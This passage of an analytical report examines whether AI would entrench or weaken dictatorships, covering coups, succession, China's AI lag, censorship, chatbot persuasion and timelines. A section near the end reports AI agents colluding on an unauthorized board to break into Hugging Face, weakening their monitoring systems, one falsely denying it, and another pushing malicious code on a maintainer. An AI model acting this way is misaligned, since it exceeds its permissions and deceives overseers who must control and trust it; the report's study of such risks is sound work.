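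Automation might therefore make coups more likely for some years before it makes them less likely. Elites can also resist more quietly by delaying a system or withholding data from it, and the officials who objected to Zero Trust had good reason to want it gone. But if the ruler automates slowly, no single step may seem worth risking their lives to stop. Each general may also hope that the ruler will replace somebody else, and existing surveillance makes it risky for generals to share their concerns with each other.

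Using AI to prevent uprisings could also weaken elite loyalty. Ministers and generals who fear a revolution have a reason to stand together, because infighting might allow revolutionaries to take power and punish them all. If AI ended that danger, they could fight one another more safely, which might raise the risk of a coup.

Plots would probably also shift from coups toward assassinations, because a coup needs many participants and an assassination may need only one or two. If each conspirator has a 10% chance of giving the plot away, a coup with 20 conspirators stays secret 12% of the time, and an assassination by two people stays secret 81% of the time. If better surveillance raises each conspirator's chance of exposure to 30%, the coup stays secret less than 0.1% of the time, and the assassination 49% of the time.

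Personal rule may also encourage assassination. Removing a leader who shares power with generals changes little unless the plotters also control the army, but if one man controls everything, including the machines, killing him may be the only way to change anything. Assassination accounted for 7% of the forced exits in Svolik's data, so a ruler who no longer faced coups would be safer overall even if assassinations doubled. But his assassination would leave behind a state organized entirely around him.

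### When the ruler dies

Surveillance can show a ruler who is plotting to replace him, but it can't give him a successor whom everyone accepts. If he names an heir, ambitious officials gain a second leader to gather around, and the heir has a reason to take power early. If he names nobody, officials may fight over power when he dies. Purges make this worse because they remove the men strong enough to threaten him, who are also the ones strong enough to hold the regime together after his death. Xi will be 74 at the 2027 party congress, where he will probably secure a fourth term, and he has no obvious successor.

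Controlling the surveillance system doesn't guarantee victory in a power struggle. When Stalin died in 1953, Lavrentiy Beria took over the Soviet secret police and its files. His colleagues were so afraid of him that they joined forces against him, and army officers arrested him within four months.

Iran's regime, by contrast, replaced a murdered leader in eight days during a war. It had a formal procedure and a candidate from the late leader's family, and the attack from abroad may have brought its factions together. None of this required AI, which suggests that regimes with working institutions can survive a succession without it, and that AI would make much difference only if it helped personalist dictatorships, which mostly lack such institutions.

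An army of machines controlled by one man would make his death more dangerous, because someone has to decide beforehand who controls the machines next. If control passes automatically to an heir, the heir gains total power the moment the ruler dies, so he has a strong motive to kill him. If control passes to a committee, its members must share a force that could destroy any of them. If no successor is chosen, power goes to whoever takes control of the machines first.

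The remaining possibility is that the machines keep following the ruler's instructions after he dies. Clare's case for lasting totalitarianism includes it, and Forethought also suggests that AI could pursue a coup leader's goals far into the future. There would be no struggle for succession because nobody would succeed the ruler. A ruler might well want this, but his relatives, generals and engineers would all do better if the machines obeyed one of them instead, and he would need help from at least some of them to set it up.

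## Whether an autocracy can stay at the AI frontier without open information

A ruler who wants to replace his generals with machines needs people who can build them. According to an old argument about science, a dictatorship will always be short of such people, because research depends on questioning what one is told and reading whatever is relevant, and a government that punishes questions gets less research. If this applies to AI, the strongest form of the view that AI entrenches dictatorships is self-defeating, because the regimes keenest to rule through advanced AI would be among the worst at developing it.

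Censorship could hold AI back by stripping useful text from the training data, cutting researchers off from foreign colleagues, driving talented people abroad, or forcing companies to spend their effort making models refuse questions. China is the best place to look for these effects, since no other autocracy builds models as good. But China also has worse access to advanced chips than the United States, so its models could lag behind American ones even without censorship.

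### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Britain, France and Japan have free information but haven't produced a frontier model in that time either, so it clearly isn't enough to reach the frontier, though it may still be necessary.

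Estimates of the lag in 2026 depend heavily on who chose the tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), a US government center that evaluates AI, put the lag at about eight months. CAISI is not neutral, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests use questions that aren't public. The table shows V4 Pro's results on six of the nine tests.

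| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

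The Beijing company Z.ai did a little better with GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was far behind on hacking. The UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in an average of 20 cases, and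 Kimi K3 in none.

The most recent comparison shows how much the choice of test matters. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's October model 55 points on the testing firm's old index, good enough for fourth place. On 27 October the firm introduced a new version, with 60% of the weight on tests that have private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 58 and GPT-6 Astra has 57, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets anyone download it, went from 3 points to 12 when the tests changed. (Moonshot hadn't yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, but the firm counts it as open.)

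Headlines that give the gap as a percentage need some care, partly because differences look small on tests where every good model scores above 90%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months. A lag of about half a year fits most of this evidence, with a smaller lag on routine coding and a larger one on hacking.

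### Chips, money and people

No published estimate seems to show how much of this lag comes from chips and how much from censorship. Most analysts who explain it point to chips. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power for AI. The United States also restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Ahmed blames export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips, and a US crackdown on companies that copy American models.

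The United States also has far more private investment in AI, with $285.9 billion in 2025 compared with China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford University figures cited by Lukianoff and Thierer. Including state funding would narrow that ratio of 23 to one, but probably not eliminate the gap. With so much less money and computing power, Chinese companies might lag by six months or more even under a free press. In that case, little of the lag would be due to censorship, although perhaps they would have caught up entirely without it.

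In CAISI's results, Chinese models lag far behind in hacking, puzzles and rewriting programs, where it's hard to see what a censor would have removed. If political censorship were limiting their knowledge, they should be weakest in subjects that censors care about, such as modern history and law, and strongest in mathematics, where they do perform well.

A broader version of the argument is that fear makes researchers less original, so Chinese companies will copy well and invent little. The basic design of every large language model does come from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. It uses a mechanism called attention, which compares each piece of a text with all the others and needs far more computation as texts get longer. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories found ways to cut the complexity of those calculations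 by an order of magnitude. He thinks they did so because they were short of chips. Their methods are a real invention, though they improve a design that came from Google.

China's researchers don't seem cut off from world science. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford's annual AI report, notes that China leads in publications and accounts for 41% of top papers. Technical work on AI rarely touches anything the party forbids, so a researcher can spend a whole career publishing on a topic like attention mechanisms without being censored.

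There is less evidence about talent. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai, so China can evidently train people who build good models. That doesn't show whether repression drives away many who would have built better ones. Finding out would require a count of leading researchers who left China or refused to return, and some way to tell whether they did so because of politics or pay.

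### What political tests do to the models

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and barred it from inciting subversion or harming the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. It must also screen for illegal content and retrain models that produce it. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

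The fullest measurement of how Chinese models handle political questions is by Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question a hundred times. The questions covered censored protests, dissidents and blocked Wikipedia pages, along with 30 milder topics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

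Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American range, so false answers are less widespread among Chinese models than refusals are.

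Pan and Xu give several reasons to think regulation is responsible for the refusals. The difference between Chinese and American models shrank on milder topics, which shouldn't have happened if Chinese models were just less capable. It was also much larger than the difference between asking the same model in Chinese and in English, so the language of the training data can't explain most of it. And ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules. But one early model is a very small sample, and Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested are also now three years old.

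Censorship matters to the race with American companies if it makes a model worse at other work. Pan told Truex that Chinese models do really well on most tasks and that nobody knows how often politics disrupts an unrelated one. Roberts saw DeepSeek refuse or make mistakes when she used it to analyze Chinese legal documents. These are anecdotes, and no study appears to have measured a loss from censorship in, say, mathematics or programming.

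The direct loss from censoring a model is probably tiny. If one task in 200 touches a forbidden subject and the model refuses 36% of those, it fails on about 0.2% of tasks. Censored models can also be very capable. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, and found it highly censored in Chinese.

Researchers could test for a hidden loss of ability by taking an open-weight Chinese model, training away its refusals and comparing its scores in mathematics and programming before and after. This would miss any harm caused by the company leaving text out of the training data. To find that, they would have to train two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Small models would be enough for a first attempt.

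### Berg's claim that chatbots teach people to question

Cameron Berg, who runs a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, argues in the Wall Street Journal essay *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism* (2026) that capable chatbots will spread habits a one-party state can't tolerate. He thinks this is a worse problem for the Communist Party than slow progress.

1. A model that learns to reason from human writing also picks up norms such as logical consistency and honest use of evidence. In a phrase quoted by Anderson (2026), in *AI and Communism*, it has "absorbed Enlightenment epistemology".
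2. People who talk to such a model every day pick up the same habits.
3. China's Great Firewall controls websites, search results and social media, which are channels that many people share. A conversation with a chatbot is private, so the firewall can't reach it.

An excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026) argues that even heavily censored Chinese chatbots have been hard to keep within the party's limits, and that American models would be more subversive. Pan and Xu's results support the first point. DeepSeek gave some kind of answer to about 64% of their questions, most of which concerned things the government suppresses.

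The third step is the weakest. Both sides of a chatbot conversation pass through the computers of a company that needs the state's permission to operate, even though the conversation may feel private. Roberts's point that a few domestic models are easier to control than a crowd of publishers also counts against Berg. A regulator that had to worry about what hundreds of millions of people posted can now put much of its effort into a few hundred registered services, few of which have many users.

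Models that people download and retrain are an exception, but the best ones need a very powerful computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, many times what a laptop has. Private users will mostly have to use much smaller models. These may still contain plenty of information about 1989, so the exception could matter a lot to dissidents but little to everyone else.

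There is hardly any evidence for or against Berg's second step. People can reason carefully at work and leave politics alone, as Soviet physicists did for decades, and students who use a model for calculus need not ask it about Tiananmen Square. Chen and Yang gave students free access to the uncensored internet, and nearly half never used it. In a similar experiment, researchers could give some students an uncensored chatbot and others a censored one, then check a year later whether the first group had become more skeptical of official claims. If both groups used their chatbots for homework and ended up with the same opinions, that would weaken Berg's argument.

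### Borrowing openness from abroad

Berg also writes that societies with free expression created these systems. That seems right, and someone who expects AI to entrench dictators can accept it, since a closed society can use what a free one has invented and published. On this view, AI development needs openness somewhere in the world, but not in the country that copies the results.

China can borrow from abroad in at least three ways. Its companies read foreign research, including Google's 2017 paper. They can train on foreign text, which also helps to repair censorship software. And they can train their models on the answers of foreign models, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling models since 2024. Osmonbekov reports that the companies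 allegedly bought subscriptions to American models in bulk and extracted "capabilities worth billions". China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can't teach much that those answers leave out. Public versions of American models have safeguards against helping hackers, so their answers on hacking may be poor training material. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on hacking. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, their lag should grow as American companies get better at blocking it.

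It's also hard to overtake a competitor by copying them, although a copier can spend the money it saves on its own ideas. The more efficient attention methods suggest that Chinese companies do some copying and also develop some ideas of their own.

A government can let developers train a model on foreign research and text and still control what the public sees. The testers who watched DeepSeek delete its own answers thought a separate layer was blocking them. A few thousand engineers with access to foreign material threaten the party much less than a billion citizens with the same access would.

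A world government is the only kind of dictatorship that couldn't copy research from free countries, because there would be none left. Bryan Caplan's estimate of the risk of totalitarianism concerns that kind of regime. But a world government would also have no rivals to fall behind, so slower research might not endanger it.

### State media in everyone's models

Influence also runs from closed countries to open ones. The main study of this, published in *Nature* in May 2026, includes the experiment described earlier, in which extra state-coordinated documents led a model to call China democratic, especially in Chinese. Something similar already happens by accident. Pan and Xu note that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data and affect what models write.

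Government text can end up in an American company's training data without anyone there intending it, because developers collect text from the open internet, and Roberts pointed out to Truex that government websites make up a huge part of it. Some governments now try to get their text into training data deliberately. Roberts described Russia putting up large numbers of websites, hoping they would be picked up by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training.

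American models sometimes apply foreign censorship too. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticizing governments. Half of the countries had strict speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The tests took place in Australia, but Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes acted as if those countries' restrictions applied there.

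These findings show that the exchange favors China, which can block American models at home while American companies keep training theirs on what Chinese state media publish. They also weaken Berg's hope for American chatbots in China, because the chatbots would be speaking Chinese, the language in which the state influences them most. Still, American models answered at least 97% of Pan and Xu's questions, and few of their answers were completely wrong. A reader in Beijing would learn far more about Liu Xiaobo from one of them than from DeepSeek.

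### What a regime needs from the frontier

An autocracy can follow closely behind the AI leader without ever leading, as China has for three years. That is probably enough for control at home. A censor needs a model that can read posts, and one of the small, fast models tested on Chinese restaurant reviews caught 92% of the coded complaints. Xinjiang's police platform ran largely on simple rules. Police may get a model six months after American companies do, but the people they are watching usually have nothing better.

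Most of the economy can also run on the second-best model. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Many autocracies don't need to be at the frontier at all, because they buy or download their AI from abroad.

Rivals with better AI are a more serious danger. A country that can't match American models at breaking into software may be unable to protect its own networks, including the ones it uses to watch its citizens. How much a lag matters also depends on the pace of progress. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a leader seven months ahead is 1.5 times as capable, and the country behind has slightly worse chatbots. If it doubles every three months, the leader is five times as capable, which could decide a war.

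However much censorship slows research, the effect matters most to the most extreme forecasts. Stephen Clare's route to permanent totalitarianism ends with a decisive advantage over rivals, and a country that is always half a year behind won't get one unless the leader stops or has a setback. A regime that only wants to stay in power at home doesn't need to be first.

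## Whether findings about today's AI carry over to far more capable AI

Dario Amodei's warning is about AI far more capable than anything censors or police use today. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that such AI might be only a year or two away, but might take considerably longer.

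Nearly all the evidence about AI in dictatorships comes from weaker systems, such as Xinjiang's policing platform and the software that screens posts on Weibo. Whether a finding about them will hold for more capable AI depends partly on why it is true. Chinese censorship slows down in a crisis partly because human reviewers can't keep up, so AI that needed no reviewers would remove much of the delay. But most alarms about plotters are false because real plotters are rare, and better AI wouldn't make them more common.

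### Amodei's four tools

Amodei expects powerful AI to give a ruler four main tools. Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen. Surveillance AI could break into almost any computer, read everyone's messages and work out who privately disagrees with the government. Propaganda AI could learn about people over years and shape their opinions. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to use the other tools.

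The people who carry out a ruler's orders today often have limits to how cruel they will be. Amodei argues that an autocracy with AI would have no such limits. This part of the argument relies mostly on drones, because a ruler with perfect surveillance but no drones would still need people to make arrests.

Some people expect nuclear weapons to deter a country from conquering others with AI. Amodei replies that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never present a clear moment for retaliation. This disagreement matters a great deal for forecasts of world conquest, but very little for a dictator who only wants to control his own country, because nuclear deterrence has never protected people from their own government.

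Others expect countermeasures, such as defensive drones and better cybersecurity. Amodei thinks these will work only for someone with comparably powerful AI, and he worries that the leading country could use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. Even if several countries kept pace, each could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself.

That last reply is his strongest, because it doesn't require any country to win the race, but it assumes that citizens lack good AI. Chinese companies already give away good models, though few people own computers that can run the best of them. Foreign governments could also help. Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to disrupt autocracies from the inside.

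He says he isn't claiming that any of these dangers is certain, or even likely. He also has a commercial interest in one of his remedies, ending US sales of advanced chips to China, because some of his company's competitors are there.

### A ruler's goals after his death

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make permanent rule technically possible. They conclude that institutions run by AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. 80,000 Hours calls their report the most extensive discussion of the subject it has seen.

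The argument relies on computers' ability to copy information exactly and repair damaged copies. Suppose each copy of a ruler's instructions has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. If the system keeps seven copies and resets them all each year to the majority version, the chance that most of them are corrupted in any one year is about one in three million. A human successor, by contrast, may abandon the ruler's instructions as soon as he takes power.

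Even if the wording of a ruler's goals is preserved exactly, their meaning may be unclear in a situation the ruler never imagined. One solution is to store the AI that understood the goals and restart an unaltered copy whenever their meaning is in doubt. But this works only if the AI adopted the right goals to begin with and nobody is strong enough to switch it off or change it. The report makes a good case that permanent rule is possible, but gives much less reason to think that anyone will achieve it.

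Keeping a ruler's goals fixed could also weaken a regime. China's Communist Party outlived Mao Zedong partly because Deng Xiaoping abandoned many of Mao's economic policies, and an AI loyal to those policies would have stopped Deng. A ruler could avoid this by giving the AI a broader goal, such as keeping the party in power. But the AI might then preserve the regime while discarding everything else the ruler cared about.

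### Citizens whose work nobody needs

Dictators usually have to bargain with their subjects to some extent, because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If citizens' work supplies 90% of a state's income, a strike by half of the workforce costs the state about 45%. If machines supply 90%, the same strike costs about 5%.

Oil gives some idea of what happens when a ruler needs less from his people. Several Persian Gulf monarchies get most of their revenue from oil and have lasted for generations. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil too, but his oil workers went on strike in autumn 1978 and cut off most of the country's exports. Automation could make a state's income more secure than oil does, because it could replace the oil workers too.

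Losing this leverage wouldn't necessarily make people poor. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a standard of living that takes 40% of output today would take 4%. A ruler might gladly pay that to avoid riots, and people who lived comfortably would have less reason to rebel, but they would have no way to make him keep paying.

The transition to far more capable AI could be dangerous for the ruler. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The powerful AI he describes has no body, so clerks and analysts might lose their jobs years before robots could replace the police. A government would then have to control many more angry graduates with the same human officers.

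### Which findings would survive

The table takes the main findings about present AI and asks what each one depends on.

| Finding | What it depends on | Would far more capable AI change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship software misses new forms of dissent | Local training data and human reviewers | Mostly. Language models have already closed much of the gap, but the first hours of a crisis may stay difficult |
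| Phone and payment records reveal contacts better than opinions | People's ability to hide what they think | Partly. AI could infer more, but only where people leave some trace of their views |
| Nobody can predict the day a revolt will start | Chance, and what people believe about one another | Probably not, though very fast policing could make prediction unnecessary |
| Most people whom the police flag are harmless | Rare plotters and scarce analysts | Plotters stay rare, but cheap independent checks would remove most false alarms |
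| Citizens learn to evade surveillance | Gaps in what the police can see | Unclear. It depends on whether citizens have good AI too |
| Officials falsify the data | Human officials who collect it | Mostly, although whoever runs the machines could still falsify it |
| China dropped zero-COVID soon after mass protests | Human guards and testers, limited money, and a virus that was already winning | Partly. Machines could staff a lockdown but might not make it work |
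| Soldiers refuse to fire, and generals stage coups | Human enforcers | Yes, if the machines obey the ruler |
| Rulers die without an accepted heir | Human successors | Only if AI keeps the ruler's goals and nobody alters them |
| A lag of half a year hardly matters at home | Citizens and rivals without much better AI | Possibly. Faster progress would make the same lag more dangerous |

Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons to doubt that better AI can fix mass prediction: real threats are rare, the data is distorted, and people adapt to surveillance. The rarity of threats is the most secure reason, but it would matter least to a ruler with millions of AI analysts. Distorted data is a problem mainly while frightened officials collect it. Adaptation is harder to judge, because people can leave their phones at home but would find it much harder to avoid a drone that followed them everywhere.

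The row on soldiers and generals matters most. A ruler whose machines would reliably crush any uprising could survive bad data, false alarms and unpredictable revolts. If he still needs soldiers, better surveillance reduces only some of his risks. Permanent rule therefore depends heavily on whether AI will obey him, unless propaganda could make his soldiers and subjects so loyal that they would never refuse his orders.

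### Whether AI can talk people into loyalty

Amodei thinks that much stronger versions of today's chatbots could essentially brainwash many or most people if embedded in their lives for months or years. If he is right, a ruler would have little to fear from preference falsification, because people's support would be sincere.

Today's models are already very good at changing minds in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human experts argue for British policies in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

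Covert persuasion has been far weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

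This experiment is the closest test so far of the slow, personal influence that Amodei fears, and it found almost none. But an economic policy may not come up often in people's chats, and a state chatbot could raise subjects the state favors unprompted. It also tested a present-day model for two months, whereas Amodei was writing about much stronger models and longer periods.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because people can refuse to have an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. A dictatorship can force people to have such conversations. China's Communist Party has pressed its members since 2019 to use an app that awards points for studying Xi Jinping's ideas, and it could add a chatbot to the app that argues with them.

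Compulsory conversations might work less well than voluntary ones, since people in a dictatorship would know without being told that the state's chatbot was meant to persuade them. The evidence on whether knowing this weakens persuasion is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people a chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations about conspiracy theories, found no detectable loss of persuasiveness when researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them.

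The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people again five to ten months later. A government could repeat the conversations every month, but nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated sessions add up.

A much smarter model might not be much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage over human debaters to the amount of information it delivers. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. People can read only a limited amount in 14 minutes, and present models may already be near that limit. To be much more persuasive, stronger AI would need another advantage, such as detailed knowledge of each person.

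Lies seem to persuade people about as well as the truth does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which is encouraging in a country with a free press, but in a dictatorship a censor could delete the corrections.

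Few of these effects have been visible outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it to visible effect by now, and he finds no evidence that they are. This lack of evidence isn't conclusive, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect, but it is a good reason not to treat a 21-point shift in a study as a forecast of what a propaganda ministry could achieve.

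Propaganda might also help a ruler a lot without changing anyone's opinion of him. In Kuran's model, whether people protest depends on how many others they expect to join. A chatbot that convinced users that their neighbors were content could keep them at home even if they all hated the government. The experiments measured people's own views of policies and conspiracy theories, so they provide little evidence about this kind of influence.

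### Taking advice from a machine

The "virtual Bismarck" could warn a ruler against mistakes that better surveillance wouldn't prevent, such as Leopoldo Galtieri's war with Britain, but the warnings would help only if the ruler listened.

Experts often defer to AI. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 data analysis specialists to develop a policy recommendation with an AI agent's help. For each of several judgment calls, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favor. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of their analytical decisions. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

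These were choices between two defensible options, and a dictator may be much more stubborn about his own survival. But his analysts and ministers would probably defer in the same way. If one AI system advised all of them, they might each bring him the same mistaken recommendation, and he could take their agreement as confirmation. Whoever controlled the system's leanings would have great influence over policy without anyone noticing.

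### Whether the machines would obey

Amodei assumes in his argument about autocracy that AI does what its owner wants. Elsewhere in the same essay, he calls training AI to follow instructions "more an art than a science" and says developers have seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He thinks these problems are solvable. Until they are solved, a ruler who replaced his army with AI would be taking a serious risk.

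Several incidents in 2026 show what that risk might look like. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

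In October, ABC News reported on two cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that went beyond its instructions in a hacking test. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

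In these cases, the agents did more than their developers wanted, whereas Nicolae Ceaușescu fell because his soldiers refused his orders. AI can refuse orders too. Costello and colleagues found that one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. But it refused because of how its developers had trained it, and a ruler with his own engineers could train a model differently.

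AI that follows orders too zealously could still be disastrous for a ruler. Drones ordered to prevent unrest might fire on a crowd he had decided to appease, or cross a border and start a war. The break-in at Hugging Face should worry him more, because hundreds of agents took part. If many machines failed together and had also weakened the systems monitoring them, he might find out too late to stop them.

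The unreliability of AI is a strong objection to forecasts of permanent rule, but a weak one to forecasts that dictatorships will last a few decades longer. Suppose AI removed every other threat to a regime but brought a 1% chance each year that the ruler would lose control of the AI. The regime would be considerably safer than an ordinary dictatorship, which has a 3% or 4% chance of falling each year, and would have an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to be about a fourteenth of that 1%.

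Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of autonomous AI, because such systems don't respond to legal sanctions. He draws on legal theory and doesn't test how well governments can control AI. Dictators also have cruder methods than the law, such as cutting the power to a data center, at least until the army and the economy can't run without the AI it hosts.

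AI systems will probably become more reliable, since AI companies have strong reasons to want obedient products. Dictators could benefit from this work, because a method that makes an AI system follow its operator's instructions would usually work whether the operator's aims are good or bad.

### How soon a ruler could have them

Forecasters now expect far more capable AI to arrive much sooner than they used to. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. The update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

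In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between what AI can do and how quickly people put it to use. They expect its main economic and social effects to take decades. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Organizations are especially slow to adopt a technology for tasks where mistakes are dangerous.

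The two forecasts are largely about different things. AI could surpass every expert in 2028 and still take many years to transform armies and police forces. Amodei would answer that powerful AI could also speed up the design and manufacture of robots. That seems likely, but the factories and power stations would still take time to build.

Dictatorships can adopt some technology very quickly when its mistakes harm ordinary citizens, as China did with its health codes. But a dictator has good reason to be careful about machines that could kill him. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that dangerous mistakes slow adoption may therefore apply more strongly to AI that guards a ruler than to AI that police use to watch everyone else.

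Software will probably spread before robots. A government can replace its censors and analysts as soon as it has a good enough model and the computers to run it, but replacing soldiers requires many robots. If capable AI arrived in 2028 and a security force replaced 8% of its original members with machines each year, 60% of the force would still be human in 2033.

For some years, a ruler could have far better surveillance than any government has now but still need people to use force. He would find his opponents much more easily, and his generals might realize that he would soon not need them. During those years, evidence about how soldiers and officials behave would remain a better guide than arguments about drone armies.

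## Which conditions favor entrenchment and which favor collapse

As long as rulers depend on soldiers and officials, the same AI could protect one dictatorship and weaken another. There are several theories of what makes the difference. Most are about digital technology or secret police in general, so applying them to AI takes some extrapolation.

### When technology helps both sides

An activist can use a phone to call a meeting, and the police can use the same phone to find out about it. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model around this problem. A government decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they organize. An opposition group decides how much effort to put into organizing. If S is the chance that the government stops the group early, and G is the chance that the group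 wins when the government doesn't, the government's chance of falling is

(1 − S) × G.

Better technology makes it easier for the government to repress and for the opposition to organize. The government always represses more, partly because repression is easier and partly because it expects stronger opponents. The opposition may organize more, or it may give up because it expects the police to stop it before it can act. The table shows the government's chance of falling, calculated with the formulas from Dragu and Lupu's worked example. The technology levels are arbitrary, and the percentages aren't estimates for any real country.

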